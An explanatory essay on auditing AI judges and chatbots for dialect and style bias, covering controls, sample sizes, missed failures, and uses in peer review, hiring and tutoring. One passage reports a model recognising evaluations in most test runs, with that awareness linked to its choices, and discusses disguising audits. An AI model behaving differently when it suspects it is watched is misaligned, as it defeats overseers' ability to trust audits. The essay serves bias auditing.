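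The control worked for four of the six judges. Qwen's preference was not statistically significant, and GLM showed none. The test may be unable to detect a language preference in these two judges, or they may not have followed the added instruction. Until someone finds out which, the lack of a preference under ordinary instructions is weaker evidence that these two are unbiased than it is for the other four. Someone could test the biased versions of Qwen and GLM on papers full of grammatical errors. If the scores they gave still didn't fall, they probably weren't following the instruction.

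A positive control also provides little evidence that an audit can detect much smaller effects. The biased GPT-5.5 gave native papers about 0.3 points more on average, so detecting its bias doesn't show that 126 papers are enough to find a gap of 0.1.

An audit should also include some pairs that differ in content, such as an essay with and without its best evidence. A judge that gives every essay an 8 would pass any test that varies only style, but it would be useless because its scores don't depend on the quality of the essay.

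### How many pairs an audit needs

The number of pairs depends mainly on how much the judge's marks vary by chance. If style changes every mark by the same amount, and the judge marks each version once, then:

pairs needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × SD² / gap²

SD is the standard deviation of repeated marks for the same text, and it counts twice because both marks in a pair vary. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of audits in which style has no effect. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80% power).

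To estimate the noise, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each judge review ten papers ten times. For four of the six judges, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points on the ten-point scale. Detecting a gap of 0.1 points with such a judge takes about 390 pairs:

7.85 × 2 × 0.5² / 0.1² ≈ 390

The number of pairs needed rises to about 1,130 for GLM, which has a standard deviation of 0.85, and to about 2,400 for Gemini, which has one of 1.24. Halving the gap quadruples the number, so detecting a gap of 0.05 points with one of the less noisy judges would take about 1,570 pairs.

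By the same formula, the 504 papers in the main experiment were enough to detect a constant gap of about 0.09 points in GPT-5.5's scores, but a gap in Gemini's scores had to be about 0.22 points to be detected. A finding of "no significant preference for native English" could therefore miss a larger gap with Gemini than with GPT-5.5. Both figures are rough, because the study's significance test counted which version scored higher and ignored by how much.

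The effect of style on marks probably varies from essay to essay. Suppose it averages 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between essays. With one mark per version, the audit needs about 590 pairs, or 1,180 marks. Marking each version ten times cuts the pairs needed to about 240 but raises the total to about 4,700 marks. Adding essays is therefore more efficient than repeating marks, unless good pairs are hard to write.

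Repeated marks still help to find effects that cancel out across essays. If style raises the marks of some essays and lowers those of others, the marks for the two versions of an essay will differ by more than repeated marks for a single version do.

An auditor who makes many comparisons will also get some false alarms. Macharla Vasu and colleagues repeated their test of native against non-native wording separately in confident papers and in cautious papers, which gave 12 comparisons across the six judges. The only significant result was that GPT-5.5 preferred native wording in confident papers (p = 0.017). Even if style had no effect, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result. Such a finding is a reason to run a new test on new papers.

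### When an audit finds no failures

Some failures are rare but serious, and an average hides them. Suppose an auditor sends a medical chatbot 300 descriptions of emergencies, all in dialect, and it advises urgent care every time. If the chatbot fails at rate p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is:

(1 − p)^300

If the true failure rate were 1%, an audit of this size would have about a 5% chance of finding no failures. The audit makes rates much above 1% implausible, but it can't rule out a rate of 1%. At that rate, a chatbot that handles a million such messages a year would fail on 10,000 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

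The cases also have to be independent. If the auditor wrote ten emergencies and rephrased each one 30 times, the test covers only ten medical situations, and 300 successes are little evidence of how the model would handle an eleventh.

### What an audit can miss

An audit covers only the features and uses it tests. A judge that ignores non-native phrasing may still penalise hedges, as the AI reviewers did, and a model that marks essays fairly may still be unfair when it writes feedback. Even small changes to the task can affect a model's judgements. When Zhao and colleagues added distracting material to the prompt, a GPT judge's accuracy at choosing the better of two sets of unit tests fell from 77% to 63%, although the tests were the same.

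In an audit that uses synthetic dialect, a model may fail because it reacts to an exaggerated imitation that no one would write, or pass because the imitation leaves out the features that cause trouble. *Dialect vs Demographics* deliberately uses a few conspicuous features, because letting people write freely could also change how hard the prompts are. The paper cautions that its results show how models respond to those features, not necessarily how they respond to native speakers. It is safer to start with messages that speakers of the dialect wrote, have other speakers check the standard English versions, and report results for natural and synthetic pairs separately.

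Audits also go out of date. Companies update the models behind their products, and the models' behaviour can change abruptly, as it did in naming Reddit users between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Auditors should therefore report the exact model version and repeat the audit when it changes. The exact guarantee for identical texts holds across versions.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In one pre-release test covered by the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own reviewers linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43%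 of transcripts from its automated audits. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Those were tests of safety in general, and an audit of style may be harder to recognise. A model that is given one ordinary essay per session has no sign that another version exists. But a prompt about an invented defendant, with a tweet as the only evidence, looks much more like an experiment. Auditors can reduce the risk that a model recognises the audit by using real requests, with their writers' permission, and by leaving out any mention of race or fairness that real users wouldn't include.

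### Auditing for people the model recognises

Pairs of texts that differ in dialect can't show whether a model favours or punishes a particular person whose writing it knows. An audit of that needs real authors who consent, because it involves sending their unsigned work to an AI company and trying to identify them. Desai and colleagues had approval from a university ethics board for their study of conference reviews, and published only aggregate results for reviews that the reviewers had not volunteered.

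The work should also be unpublished, because the model may know how other people received published work. Even volunteers' private files need checking. Contributors gave Desai and colleagues 398 reviews, and the text of 19 was already public, though without the contributors' names.

The audit then needs controls that the volunteers did not write. For each volunteer's text, the auditor could add one of similar quality on the same subject by someone the model can't identify. If the model treats both texts alike, it may be responding to the subject rather than the author. Another writer's text, rewritten in the volunteer's style, would be a stricter control. If the model attributes the rewritten text to the volunteer and marks it higher than the original, the content can't be the reason, but the style itself might be.

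Auditors can sort the volunteers beforehand by asking the model how familiar it is with each name. They should do this in a separate session, over a connection that doesn't reveal the account holder's email address. But the people most willing to volunteer may not be the ones most at risk, since a company's harshest critics have good reason not to send it their unpublished work.

### Using the same checks in training

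Developers can also use counterfactual pairs to train a model. Part of the problem may start in training, when a reward model scores possible answers and the developer adjusts the main model to produce answers that score well. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models often score texts in African American English lower than other texts.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from separately weighted criteria drawn from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A grader can score most of the criteria by reading a single answer, but it can't detect discrimination that way, because an unfavourable answer might be correct. Instead, it compares the model's answer with new answers to the same prompt without the user's demographic details, and scores whether the substance changed. It checks for flattery in the same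 way, by removing the user's stated opinion from the prompt.

When the researchers penalised flattery, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics not in the training data. In another experiment, they trained reward models on deliberately gender-biased ratings. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while those built from separate criteria passed on much less of it.

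These checks remove what users state about themselves but leave their writing style unchanged. A similar check for style would compare a model's answers to the same question written in two dialects. The result is hard to predict, because when Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give both dialects the same score, the gap between paired tweets grew for most traits. Auditors would still have to test the trained model on features and topics that the training left out. Otherwise the audit might only show that the model had learned to pass the checks used in training.

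### Blind peer review

A conference that uses AI reviewers can remove authors' names and affiliations before the model sees a paper. This takes almost no effort and guarantees equal treatment for two papers that differ only in those details. Self-citations are harder to remove. In Desai and colleagues' test, Opus 5.5 named an author of 61% of the 18 papers with self-citations and 30% of the 102 without them. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a conference can still ask authors to write "Smith found" instead of "we found in earlier work".

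Rewriting the whole paper isn't worth the risk. It barely reduced Opus 5.5's ability to name the authors, so it provides no useful guarantee of anonymity, and it may change hedges that indicate how strong the evidence is.

An audit can measure preferences that remain after names are removed, such as a preference for confident wording. If a conference finds that preference in the model it uses as a judge, it can choose another model or stop the model from deciding borderline papers. The conference should remove the names first, because that is easy and exact, and then audit the model on the anonymous papers before using it on real submissions.

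An audit of the conference's model does not protect the reviewers' own anonymity, because a paper's author can paste a review into any model and ask who wrote it. Rewriting the review offers more protection, since it made the six researchers much harder to identify from their private reviews. The reviewer should check the rewritten version, because an error in it could harm the paper's author.

### A coding test for job applicants

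For a coding test, an employer can use unit tests to mark correctness and, if the job requires readable code, a person or an LLM judge to mark readability. Style then can't affect the correctness mark, though the tests may miss some errors. The employer can also run every program through a formatter before marking readability. Deleting comments or renaming variables would go too far, because comments and variable names are part of what the readability mark should measure.

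Unit tests should come first because they can determine most of a program's mark without the judge. The audit should then concentrate on the readability mark. Programs work well for counterfactual pairs because a computer can produce hundreds of pairs by changing the layout or swapping one clear name for another, then run the tests to confirm that both versions behave the same way. People still need to check that the new names are as clear as the old ones.

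Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias and publish the results or face fines (SHRM, *NYC Clarifies Who and What Is Covered Under AI Bias Law*). The definition of such a tool, quoted by CIO Dive, begins with "any computational process, derived from machine learning", so an LLM judge whose scores decide who gets an interview would probably count.

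A legal audit of this kind could catch some effects of style, but only indirectly. Audits of hiring tools usually compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races or ethnicities. Suppose a tool selects 20% of one group. In another group, equally qualified, 30% of applicants write in a style that halves their chances:

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%

The second group's rate is 85% of the first group's, which is above the 80% threshold for disparate impact. The tool would look acceptable although it halves some people's chances because of how they write. The comparison could also reveal a gap that comes from differences in training rather than style. Counterfactual pairs would distinguish the two cases, so an employer that wants to know the effect of style has to test for it specifically.

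The law's enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found it "ineffective", citing problems with how the city handled complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice of AI use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Such a ban could cover a penalty for style that falls mainly on one protected group, but someone would first have to discover the penalty.

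### A tutoring chat

Removing style would also remove much of what a tutor needs. If a student writes "the force push more because it have more speed", a rewriting model might accidentally correct the physics along with the grammar. A language tutor would lose the mistakes it is supposed to correct. The service can still keep the student's name, email address and profile away from the model. Those details then can't affect the answers unless the student mentions them in the chat, but the student's style still can. The tutor also can't use the profile to remember what the student has already learned.

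For tutoring, the audit should therefore come before any attempt to remove style. The auditor could collect real questions that contain a known misconception, rewrite each one in several styles, and show teachers only the replies. The replies don't have to match, since a beginner may need a longer explanation. The teachers should check whether each reply identifies the misconception and gets the facts right, and whether the replies are equally demanding of the student.

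The closest evidence suggests this is worth testing. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who put short biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were less accurate, and more likely to withhold information or sound patronising, when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. But the biographies stated the user's background rather than leaving the models to infer it from style. The models are also old, and the study tested multiple-choice answers rather than tutoring.

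The auditor should also compare whole sessions rather than single questions, because a tutor sees more of the student's style over a long conversation, and an easy reply early on can lead to easier questions later. Fixing the student's messages in advance ensures that any difference comes from the tutor, but the conversation soon stops making sense when the tutor asks something the script doesn't cover. Using another model to play the student keeps the conversation natural, but that model may itself make students who write in one style seem less able. Running some sessions each way would show whether the result depends on the method. The auditor could then test the most worrying cases with real students who agree to take part.
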